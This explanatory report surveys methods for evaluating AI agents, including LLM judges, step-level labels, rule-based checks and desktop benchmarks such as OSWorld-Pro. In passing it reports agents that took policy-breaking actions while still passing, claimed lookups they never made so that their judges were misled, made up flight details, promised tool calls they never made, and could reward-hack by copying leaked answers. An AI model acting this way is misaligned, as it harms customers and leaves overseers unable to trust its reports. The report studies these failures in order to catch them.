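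Newer judges are probably more accurate, but comparing 86% with 97% doesn't show by how much, because the questions, available information and samples also changed. The evidence doesn't support 60–70% as a general figure for judges without expert refinement, since most of the judges described above did better. The claim that experts can raise accuracy to 90–95% is plausible for narrow, well-defined questions. Testing it would require grading the same new trials with one judge before and after experts revised its instructions, which none of these studies did.

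### Known biases

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists biases that earlier research found in LLM judges. The judges tend to favour the first of two answers, longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and text from their own model family. The order of answers matters when a developer asks a judge which of two trajectories is better, but not when the judge gives a single trajectory a pass or a fail. Running each comparison in both orders shows how often the verdict changes.

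BabelJudge tests for such biases without human labels. The software worsens a good text in a known way, such as by repeating sentences, and has the judge choose between the two versions. A small Qwen model preferred the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. In English, it gave the same verdict only 63% of the time when the order of the two versions was swapped. These results are weak evidence about current judges because they come from ten source texts per language and a single small model, but the method is easy to reuse. KC describes similar changes to agent trajectories, such as a wrong argument in a tool call, but doesn't report results for them. The kitchen shop could change a $40 refund to $400 in a stored trajectory and check whether its judge detects the error.

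Judges don't always favour agents from their own model family. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge overstated the GPT-4o agent's success rate by 8 percentage points, less than it overstated Claude's or Qwen's. Ma and colleagues regraded every trajectory with judges from two other model families and found nearly the same ranking, with no sign that their Claude judge favoured Claude agents.

### Calibrating a judge against experts

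Evaluators calibrate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts and revising its instructions until the remaining errors are small enough for the purpose. At the kitchen shop, two employees who know the refund policy could label the same trials separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The shop should settle any disagreements between them first, because a judge can't reliably follow a rule that the experts interpret differently.

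The employees then read the trials where the judge's verdict differs from theirs. If the judge passes agents that promise a refund but never make one, the shop can add an instruction to require a successful `process_refund` call in the trajectory. Chong and colleagues use a rule of this kind. If a subgoal needs a tool and the trajectory contains no call to it, the judge must mark the subgoal as incomplete, whatever the agent wrote. Bhavsar advises getting the judge right on the three most important types of failure before adding more. This is sensible, although the guide's accuracy figures lack a source.

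The shop should measure the final judge on trials that nobody used to revise its instructions. Otherwise, the result may only show that the judge handles the examples its instructions were written for. The shop should also report recall separately from the share of failures that the judge wrongly passes, so that it can tell whether the measured success rate is too high or too low.

Recall is harder to measure when successes are rare. If 10% of trials succeed, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 successes, and a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. The shop can use the experts' time more efficiently by sampling the judge's passes and failures separately, as Yang and colleagues did, and then weighting the results.

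In the example at the start of this section, the judge passed 27% of the trials and failed 73%. Suppose experts check 100 of each and find 33 real successes among the passes and one among the failures. The estimated success rate is 0.27 × 33% + 0.73 × 1%, or 9.6%, close to the true 10%. This method doesn't use error rates from other trials, so it avoids the problem that made the correction fail on WebArena, as long as the shop repeats the check for each agent it compares. The shop should also repeat the check when it changes the judge's model or the refund policy.

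Calibration can't make up for facts missing from the judge's input. Chong and colleagues point out that their judge reads only the trajectory, so it can't determine whether the database changed if a tool reports success and then fails silently. The shop still needs to query the database to confirm the refund.

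## AgentProcessBench and the grading of individual steps

A developer who sees only the final result of a trial can tell that an agent failed, but not where it went wrong, and can miss a serious mistake in a trial that ended well. Grading individual steps can help with both problems, provided that graders agree on what makes a step good. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label every action in 1,000 trajectories as effective, neutral or harmful, and then tested how well 20 language models could assign the same labels.

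### Reference paths and progress rates

Earlier methods compared an agent's steps with references stored in advance. *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) divides tool use into six abilities: planning, reasoning, choosing a tool, understanding its parameters, following instructions and reviewing the result. It tests each ability separately and scores the model's answers against a reference path. The benchmark has 23,305 test cases, and a query takes 5.8 tool calls on average, according to *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025).

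Separate scores can show what a model is bad at. In *ToLeaP* (2025), a small Qwen coding model that had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, scored 99% on following instructions but only 51% on understanding parameters. The scores also depend on the answer format. Another Qwen model scored 99% on following instructions in JSON but 67% in plain text, so a low score for a step doesn't always mean that the model lacks the ability.

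T-Eval is a static test. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, let agents act in working environments and measured how far they got. AgentBoard has 1,013 test environments across nine kinds of task, including household chores in a text-based world, games, websites and spreadsheets. For most of them, the researchers wrote a list of subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, the agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. The *progress rate* after t steps is

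r = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

where K is the number of subgoals and f is 1 if state sᵢ satisfies subgoal gₖ, and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is the largest share of subgoals that the agent has reached so far. When GPT-4 opened the fridge, its progress rate rose from 0 to 25%. Detours don't lower the rate, and neither does undoing earlier work, because the formula takes the maximum.

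Progress rates can separate agents that almost always fail. Mistral-7b completed 3.9% of the tasks and Llama2-13b 2.1%, but their progress rates were 24.6% and 18.9%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-4 and the much weaker Vicuna-13b were only 3 points apart in progress (76.5% and 73.3%) but 17 points apart in success (39.0% and 21.9%). Getting most of the way through a WebShop task was easy, so the success rate was more informative.

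The progress rates had a correlation above 0.95 with human ratings on each of the eight tasks checked. The raters were four of the researchers themselves, though they didn't see the automatic scores.

### Labels for effectiveness

AgentProcessBench needs no stored path or list of subgoals. Annotators read the whole trajectory and give each of the agent's messages one of three labels:

- **+1** if the step is correct and moves the task forward. Finding and correcting an earlier mistake also counts.
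- **0** if the step is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web page that turns out to be offline.
- **−1** if the step is wrong or harmful, for example because the agent misreads a result, breaks a policy or repeats a failed action without changing anything.

Every step that depends on an error also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Fan and colleagues call this rule *error propagation*. It stops an agent from earning credit for carefully carrying out a bad plan.

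The 200 tasks come in equal numbers from four benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; GAIA, for web research; BFCL, for tool calls; and τ²-bench, for customer service. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models each attempted every task, which produced 8,509 steps to label.

Two annotators with computer science training labelled each trajectory. They agreed on 89.1% of steps (κ = 0.767) and settled the rest by discussion. They could see the official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, which may have raised their agreement. To test this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The researchers conclude that the suggestions caused little bias, but 84.1% is probably a better estimate of how often independent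 annotators agree.

### One refund under three schemes

Suppose the kitchen shop's agent, handling the broken kettle, first looks up order 4417 by mistake, notices that it is for a toaster, and looks up order 4471. It then checks an unrelated older order from the same customer. Finally, it refunds the 40 dollars without verifying the customer's identity and sends a truthful confirmation. The refunds table is correct, so the trial counts as a success in an end-to-end evaluation.

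The table compares three ways to grade the steps. The reference path is the same as before: check identity, look up the order, pay the refund and confirm. The subgoals are that identity is confirmed, the order is found, the refund is recorded and the customer is correctly informed.

| Step | Stored call at this position | Progress rate | Effectiveness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the wrong order | `verify_identity`: no match | 0% | −1 |
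| 2. Corrects the mistake | `get_order`: match | 25% | +1 |
| 3. Checks an irrelevant order | `process_refund`: no match | 25% | 0 |
| 4. Pays without an identity check | `send_confirmation`: no match | 50% | −1 |
| 5. Confirms the refund | none left | 75% | −1 |

Matching against the reference path does not distinguish the harmless detour from the unauthorised payment. If the agent had verified the customer's identity just before paying, it would still have matched only one of the four stored calls. But the effectiveness labels for the payment and the confirmation would have changed to +1, and the progress rate would have reached 100%.

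The progress rate shows that the agent missed a subgoal, but not how serious the omission was. An agent that followed every rule and then forgot to send the confirmation would also get 75%. If the shop had not listed the identity check as a subgoal, the careless agent would have scored 100%.

The error-propagation rule makes the last label debatable. The confirmation is true, and most people would accept it on its own, but it reports a payment that the agent should not have made. Under this rule, a single mistake can lead to several negative labels. Fan and colleagues found that 48% of steps were incorrect in failed τ²-bench trials, compared with 8% in successful ones, and they found similar gaps in the other benchmarks. They infer that trials fail through an accumulation of mistakes, but one early error with many consequences would produce the same pattern.

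### How well language models label steps

Labelling by hand is slow, so using this method in practice requires a model as the grader. AgentProcessBench measures how many steps each model labelled the same way as the annotators, and how often it identified the first error in a trajectory or correctly found none. The last row of the table is calculated from the published shares of correct steps.

| Grader | Steps labelled correctly | First error identified |
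|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Always "+1" | about 63% | not available |

A grader that approved every step would therefore beat some of the tested models. On the BFCL tasks it would get about 77% of steps right, more than GPT-5.2 did with or without thinking. Step accuracy is hard to interpret without this comparison, just as a whole-trial judge's accuracy is without the base rate.

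Both the best commercial model and the best open-weight model gave too many steps a +1, and they had the most trouble grading neutral steps. Part of the difficulty is that people often can't tell whether a search was useful until they see what the agent did with the results, but the models were instructed to judge each step only by what was known at the time.

The models also missed faulty tool calls, small factual errors in long texts, and actions that the agent repeated without changing its approach. Sometimes they rejected a good step because of a rule that didn't exist. On the longest quarter of trajectories, their success rate at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. This is a problem for debugging, since long trajectories are the ones a developer would most like to avoid reading. All 20 models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may well do better.

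Averaging step labels can mislead a developer even when the labels are correct. The smallest Qwen3 model completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

### Whether to grade the outcome or the path

Anthropic's engineers prefer to grade the result, because requiring a fixed sequence of steps penalizes valid alternatives, but they also recommend partial credit. In their example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund should score higher than one that fails immediately. They also tell developers to read many trajectories, partly to find out whether a failed agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

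The engineers' advice is more compatible with process-level evaluation than it sounds. They mainly object to a fixed sequence of steps. Giving partial credit still requires deciding which intermediate results count, which amounts to choosing subgoals.

Those who favour process-level evaluation argue that grading only outcomes misses broken rules, lucky successes and the point where a failure began. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of an agent that planned a camping trip from its model's general knowledge instead of using tools that supply current data. The plan read well, but the campgrounds in it might have been closed. Cao and colleagues found a clearer case of luck in τ-bench. The simulated customer sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action, yet some of these trials passed by accident.

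The objection that valid alternatives get punished applies most strongly to reference paths. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers step-by-step comparison with a reference path, but recommends it for well-defined workflows where the developer knows which tools the agent should call and in what order. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* includes looser comparisons that accept extra calls or ignore order. But if the comparison ignores order, an agent passes even when it checks the customer's identity after paying the refund.

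Subgoals allow more freedom, but the agent still has to reach each one. AgentBoard rewrote about 5% of its problems so that each had only one possible sequence of subgoals. A company can't rewrite its customers' requests this way, so it would need to store alternative lists of subgoals.

Effectiveness labels largely avoid this objection, because an unexpected step can get a +1 if it helps. The objection still applies only when a grader invents a requirement or relies too much on the official solution. But someone has to judge every new trajectory, whereas a reference path or a list of subgoals can be reused. Reasonable people also disagree about some steps. And the labels don't measure severity, so looking up the wrong order counts the same as paying a stranger.

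### How many successes broke a rule

The more often agents succeed by improper means, the stronger the case for checking their process. Cao and colleagues' figures of 27% to 78% for τ-bench overstate how often agents took a forbidden action, because several of their six added checks concern only what the agent told the customer.

The airline results allow a narrower estimate. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 together succeeded in 296 trials, and 131 of these (44%) failed at least one check. The published breakdown by type of error is consistent with a total of 50 actions that broke the airline's policy.

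| Model | Successful airline trials | Failed any added check | Policy-breaking actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 | 32 | 13 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 96 | 36 | 14 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 80 | 63 | 23 |

If each of these actions occurred in a different trial, about 17% of the successes involved one. The share was about 11% for GPT-5 and 29% for Mistral-Large-3. The true rates could be lower, because some trials may have included several of these actions, or higher, because the LLM judge may have missed some. Even so, the estimates are high enough to matter to an airline. The other errors can also cause harm, since a customer who is told the wrong cancellation rule may act on it.

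Developers can also use the type of error to decide what to fix. After the customer had agreed, GPT-5 sometimes promised to act but never made the tool call. Mistral-Large-3 more often got refund calculations wrong or made up flight details. These problems need different fixes, and a success rate alone would not have distinguished them.

### What process scores add

*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether process scores carry extra information. The study used 1,451 trajectories from 15 models on τ²-bench's banking tasks. An automated grader, which was not shown the model's identity or the task's score, rated seven aspects of each trajectory: interpreting the goal, tracking the state, planning, choosing actions, monitoring progress, recovering from errors and knowing when to stop. Each aspect got 0, 0.5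 or 1, or no score if the trajectory gave no chance to judge it.

The researchers then tried to predict each model's average task score on a scale from 0 to 100. They fitted a linear formula to seven of the eight model families, used it to predict the scores of the eighth, and repeated this with each family left out in turn. One version used only scores on ordinary benchmarks of skills such as reasoning and knowledge, another used only the process scores, and a third used both.

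The formula includes a penalty that keeps it from fitting noise. For the main results, the researchers chose the penalty's size after trying several values on all 15 models. In a stricter check, they chose it separately for each prediction, without using data from the model family being predicted.

| Information used | Average error, main result | Average error, stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the other models | 8.46 points | not applicable |
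| Ordinary benchmarks | 6.91 points | 7.80 points |
| Process scores | 4.83 points | 4.84 points |
| Both | 4.63 points | 6.07 points |

Process scores predicted the results better than ordinary benchmarks did either way. Combining the two no longer helped in the stricter check, so the earlier benefit may have come from the choice of penalty.

This doesn't yet show that process scores can predict how an agent will do on new tasks, because the process scores and task scores come from the same trajectories. The automated grader also worked from a list of required actions and valid final states, so an agent that skips a required action will usually get low scores on both. A better test would use process scores from one set of tasks to predict success on another.

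The process scores help locate the difficulty. All 15 models did much better at planning (65 to 84 out of 100) than at knowing when to stop (30 to 50). Some errors also recurred when Guo and colleagues restarted trials from the same point. Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked a stolen card without the required verification in all three attempts, and did so again in all three attempts when told to check the requirements first. GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 avoided this mistake but did not complete the protective action in that step.

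A faulty step is not necessarily the cause of a failure, however. The researchers also edited single steps in stored trials, repairing some and damaging others, and let the agent continue. The average score did not change in 12 of 17 groups of these tests. Repairing the name of a tool led to success in one attempt but not in another. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a developer should rerun the agent several times before concluding that a low-scoring step caused the failure.

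Step labels can also help to choose among several attempts at a task. Fan and colleagues had models pick the best of eight trajectories for each task in a set from GAIA. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode chose by predicted outcome alone, the success rate was 56.6%. When it also used step labels to choose among the trajectories it expected to succeed, the rate rose to 64.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the rate rose only from 56.6% to 58.5%. All the published rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 53, so these gains amount to four tasks and one task. The success rate improved with all five graders, which is more convincing than any single result.

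### Checking recorded actions with fixed rules

Some rules are precise enough for code to check. The kitchen shop could require a successful `verify_identity` call for the same customer before every `process_refund` call. A check for this rule would catch the improper refund, allow any number of extra steps, and give the same result every time.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applies this idea to agents that search a company's records. The software observes an agent and drafts rules about what the agent must check and which records it may use. A person corrects the draft. Code then checks the agent's recorded searches, documents and citations against the rules, without using an LLM judge or the agent's stated reasoning. An agent can't pass by merely claiming to have looked something up, which is how the web agents in AgentRewardBench often misled their judge.

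GroundEval has three kinds of question. *Silence* questions ask whether something happened, and the agent must search the relevant places before answering no. *Perspective* questions ask what a particular employee could have known on a particular date, so the agent must not use later documents or ones that employee couldn't access. *Counterfactual* questions ask whether one event led to another, and the agent needs evidence for both events and the link between them.

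Each trial gets an answer score A and a trajectory score T, and the combined score is

S = (a × A + b × T) × (1 − v)²

where v is the rate of forbidden accesses among the agent's tool calls. The weights a and b are 0.3 and 0.7 for silence questions, 0.4 and 0.6 for perspective questions, and 0.5 each for counterfactual ones. If half the calls break a rule, the agent keeps only a quarter of its score.

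In one example, an agent said that a page did not exist, although it had never opened the document that would have proved it wrong. It received an answer score of 0 and a combined score of 0.19, while two language models rated the same answer 0.90 and 0.85. The comparison is unfair to the two models because they saw only the question and the agent's reply, not the correct answer or the record of its searches. Checking the reply against an answer key would also have caught the error.

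Flynt is especially concerned with correct answers that an agent reaches from forbidden or insufficient evidence, and calls them "state-invalid correct". The study offers a way to detect these answers, but it doesn't count how often they occur, and the agent gave the wrong answer in all three worked examples.

The first results also raise doubts about the test. It had 96 questions about a simulated company, and the only agent tested used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With access to the company's records, the agent's answer score was 0.36 on silence questions and 0.06 on counterfactual ones. Without any records, the same model scored 0.49 and 0.22. Searching the records may have misled the agent, or the questions or answer rules may be flawed. Finding out would require reading the trajectories.

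Fixed rules can cover only what the software records and what someone thought to write down. If the shop's scaffold puts a customer's details directly into the model's instructions, no tool call shows that the agent used them. If the trial used to draft the rules never involved a refund, the draft will have no rule about identity checks, and the reviewer has to notice that one is missing.

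## OSWorld-Pro and the scoring of progress through subgoals

OSWorld is the best-known test of agents that operate a whole desktop. It gives the agent an instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs Linux. The agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. When the agent stops, a script checks the resulting files and settings. Tasks include copying the last two slides of a presentation and giving an image a green background. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks, and students who didn't know the software completed about 72% of them.

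As in other end-to-end tests, the agent can take any route. According to Epoch AI, about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with code. Most tasks are short, with a median of six actions. The best agents now do better than the students. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured scores of 91.6% for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on a representative set of 50 tasks.

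OSWorld-Pro, a newer benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, uses similar desktops but grades the agent's progress at every step.

### Failures that were the grader's mistake

OSWorld's scoring scripts can be too strict or too lax. In one task, the agent must find rental cars available "from the 10th to the 11th", but the script also requires a pickup time of noon. In another, the agent must zoom out a little, and the script accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the maintainers fixed about 300 reported problems, which took around ten people two months. In one task, the agent had to double the line spacing of two paragraphs. It could reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone, but the answer key didn't allow for both.

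A year later, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 trials that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every trial. Two groups of people then independently reviewed the 74 trials on which the models disagreed and 30 of the others.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
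| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

One of the broken OSWorld tasks involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The result also depends on who labels the trials. On the 104 trials that all the labellers reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one model to 20.2% according to one group of people.

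These are shares of failures, not of all trials. If an agent fails half its OSWorld trials and 14% of those failures are grader errors, its true success rate is about 7 percentage points higher than reported. That assumes all the recorded successes are real, which the audit didn't check.

The share of wrong verdicts may be larger for today's best agents, because they have fewer real failures but a faulty script can still fail them every time. *VeriCUA* (2026), which tests an automated verifier, provides some evidence of this kind of error. The official script was at fault in about 18 of the 28 OSWorld trials that the verifier appeared to have wrongly passed.

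The audit also looked for the causes of the 122 genuine failures. In 36 of them, the main problem was that the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The two language models agreed fairly well on whether a verdict was right (κ = 0.71) but much less on why the agent had failed (κ = 0.41).

### Four questions about each step

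*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such problems visible by dividing tasks into subgoals. Its 305 tasks use 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. Of these tasks, 117 involve less common applications, 109 require at least four applications, and 79 run on unfamiliar versions of Linux or its desktop.

Language models wrote the tasks and split them into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. People corrected the lists and dropped tasks in which the later subgoals didn't depend on the earlier ones. Annotators then went through recorded trajectories and answered four questions about each step:

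1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Is that subgoal feasible in this environment?
3. Did the step make visible progress toward it?
4. Did the step complete it for the first time?

This produced 67,264 labels, or four for each of about 16,800 steps. At an average of 55 steps per trajectory, that is one trajectory per task.

In a simple example from the annotators' instructions, the agent has to open `Presentation.PPT`, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file as `Presentation V2.PPT`. Each of these is a subgoal. Suppose an agent takes the following steps and then stops.

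| Step | Subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the presentation | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Clicks "New Slide" with the last slide selected | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Clicks beside the title box | 3 | yes | no | no |
| Types the title into the box | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Looks at the finished title again | 3 | yes | no | no |
| Opens the "Save As" window | 4 | yes | yes | no |

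The agent has completed three of the four subgoals. A script that checked for the new file would give it zero, the same score as an agent that never opened the presentation.

If `Presentation.PPT` were missing, the first subgoal would be infeasible, and the annotator would also have to answer "no" to the questions about progress and completion. Creating an empty file with the same name wouldn't change this. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026), which describes the method behind these tasks, warns that language models often refer to files or applications that don't exist when they write tasks. Wang and colleagues kept tasks with infeasible subgoals because real users also ask for impossible things, but they left these subgoals out of the main score.

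### How well the judge answers the four questions

People labelled only the recorded trajectories, so an LLM judge has to grade new agents. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, receives the whole trajectory in one request, including the screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning. The table compares its answers with the annotators' labels. The last column shows how well a second person, who had not seen the annotators' labels, matched them.

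| Measure | Judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal (macro-F1) | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasible (macro-F1) | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Progress (macro-F1) | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completed at this step (macro-F1) | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Subgoals with the right final status | 94.1% | 95.6% |

*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, and *macro-F1* averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. Annotators considered the subgoal feasible at about 85% of steps, so a judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46. Compared with that baseline, 61.9 is a weak result. The judge called the subgoal infeasible at only 5.1% of steps, compared with 15.3% for the annotators, so it must have missed at least about two thirds of the steps the annotators marked infeasible.

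People also found it harder to judge feasibility than completion. An option may be missing from a menu or hidden in a submenu that the agent hasn't opened yet, and a screenshot may not show which.

The judge is much better at deciding whether the agent completed a subgoal. It is right for 94.1% of subgoals, well above the roughly 65% it would get by always answering "completed". But the main score of OSWorld-Pro is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal, and a single wrong label can change a task's result. If the judge's errors were independent, it would label all nine or so subgoals correctly in about 57% of tasks. The errors probably cluster, so the true figure should be higher, but the published accuracy for single subgoals doesn't establish how reliable the main score is.

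### Why the two rankings differ

Wang and colleagues ran 14 models once each, at their highest available reasoning settings. The table shows nine of them.

| Model | Tasks with all feasible subgoals completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
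| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 67.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 58.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first by task score and sixth by subgoal score, and the reverse is true of GPT-5.6 Luna. Their task scores differ by only about ten of the 305 tasks, and each score has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the order of the top six by task score could be due to chance.

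The gap between the two columns shows that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are concentrated in relatively few tasks. The model completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals. If it had an independent 93.1% chance of completing each one, it would complete every subgoal in about 52% of tasks with the average of 9.2 subgoals (0.931^9.2). Allowing for differences in the number of subgoals per task raises this to about 55%. Its actual rate was 74.8%.

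Missed subgoals should cluster somewhat within tasks, because subgoals depend on each other and some tasks are harder than others. An agent that can't create a spreadsheet can't add formulas or a chart to it, so one mistake can cause it to miss several subgoals. The high task rate is therefore not evidence that the agent recovers well from its mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 7% of subgoals, all of them in the 25% of tasks it didn't complete, or two or three per failed task. Claude Opus 4.8 failed slightly fewer tasks but missed five or six subgoals in each, which is why it ranks higher on task completion but lower on subgoals. A developer might look for late omissions in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and early breakdowns in Claude Opus 4.8's, though the averages don't show where in a task the subgoals were missed.

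Partial credit also changes how models rank on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld made by its original team. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives partial credit for an average of 27 checkpoints per task, but checks them only in the final state, so the agent can work in any order. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The two measures can also rank settings of the same model differently. In Snorkel AI's list of results, *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 completed 36.9% of tasks at high effort and 33.3% at the next higher setting, while its partial credit rose from 68.9% to 73.1%.

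The completion rate matters more to someone who needs a reimbursement claim submitted, since a form with most fields filled in may be useless.

### Weak actions and wasted steps

The step labels in OSWorld-Pro also show which actions tend to fail and where an agent spends its time. The first two columns of figures in the table give the share of actions that made progress on a feasible subgoal. The other two give the average number of steps an agent spent on a subgoal.

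| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 8.7 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

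MiniMax M3 often missed its target, for example when it tried to close a window but didn't hit the button, and better planning wouldn't fix that. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have nearly the same task score, but 4.8 was much better at dragging and moving the pointer, a difference their success rates don't show.

Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 40 steps on average on an infeasible subgoal, four times as many as Claude Opus 5. Giving up quickly saves time and money if the subgoal is impossible, but an agent can give up on one that only looks impossible. These averages may be based on few cases, since only 2% of subgoals in the annotated trajectories were attempted and infeasible. The progress figures also depend on one of the tasks the judge does less well, so small differences between models mean little.

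In one trial, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 steps in a row that had nothing to do with the task. Scored by outcome alone, this trial was a full success. The total number of steps would have shown that it was slow, but not at which point the agent stopped making progress.

An evaluator can measure efficiency without labelling each step. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives the shortest sequence of actions a person would need for each OSWorld task. The leading agents of 2025 took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Weighting the results by efficiency lowered the best agent's score from 41.4% to 15.6%. An agent can use a different sequence of actions, but it loses points if that sequence is longer.

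Fewer steps don't always mean less time. Kimi K3 averaged only 42 steps per task on OSWorld-Pro, partly because it can put several actions into one step, but it produced about 126,000 tokens. On OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score but took 4.4 times as long per task.

More reasoning can also save time. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6% and its average time per task fell from 492 to 268 seconds. At the low setting, the model kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations.

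### Whether process scoring makes the test harder

Wang and colleagues call OSWorld-Pro substantially more challenging than OSWorld. The top Opus model scores 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. This gap doesn't show that process scoring is stricter, because the tasks also differ. OSWorld-Pro's tasks need more applications, run on less familiar systems and allow 250 turns instead of 100. Even under the same grading, MiniMax M3 completed 40.2% of the tasks with less common applications but only 10.1% of those on unfamiliar systems. To isolate the effect of scoring, the researchers would have to write final-state checks for the OSWorld-Pro tasks and grade the same trajectories both ways.

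The main OSWorld-Pro score is also still a completion rate, so an agent that fails at the first subgoal scores the same as one that fails at the ninth. One of the paper's arguments for process scoring is that outcome tests have this same problem. Only the share of completed subgoals gives credit for getting further.

The scoring is more lenient than a final-state check in that a subgoal counts as completed if the judge marks it complete at any step. An agent that adds the closing slide and later deletes it by accident can therefore keep the credit, while a script that checked the saved file would find the slide missing.

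In other cases, the scoring may be too strict. The judge can label each step only with the current subgoal or the next one. If an agent notices a wrong title while saving the presentation and goes back to correct it, the judge has no proper label for the correction, which belongs to an earlier subgoal. OSWorld 2.0 avoids this problem by checking only the final state.

Wang and colleagues also present process scoring as an answer to reward hacking, in which an agent gets the right result by improper means. But none of the four questions is about whether an action was allowed, so an agent that completed a subgoal by copying a leaked answer could still get "yes" for both progress and completion.

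The judge may also favour its own model family, since GPT-5.6 Sol grades itself, two other GPT-5.6 models and their competitors. Wang and colleagues chose a judge from this family because the other models they tried couldn't accept hundreds of screenshots in one request. They were reassured that Sol's grades placed it below four other models by tasks completed, but a neutral judge might have placed it lower still. The three GPT-5.6 models rank highest by subgoals completed. That ranking may be accurate, but checking it would require people to label some trajectories from each model family.

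### What the labels cost

Annotation took more than 5,000 hours, or at least 16 hours per task and about 18 minutes per step. An annotator needed 5 to 20 hours for one trajectory. A reviewer then labelled the same trajectory independently, compared the two sets of labels, and sent the work back if the two differed on more than 5% of the steps.

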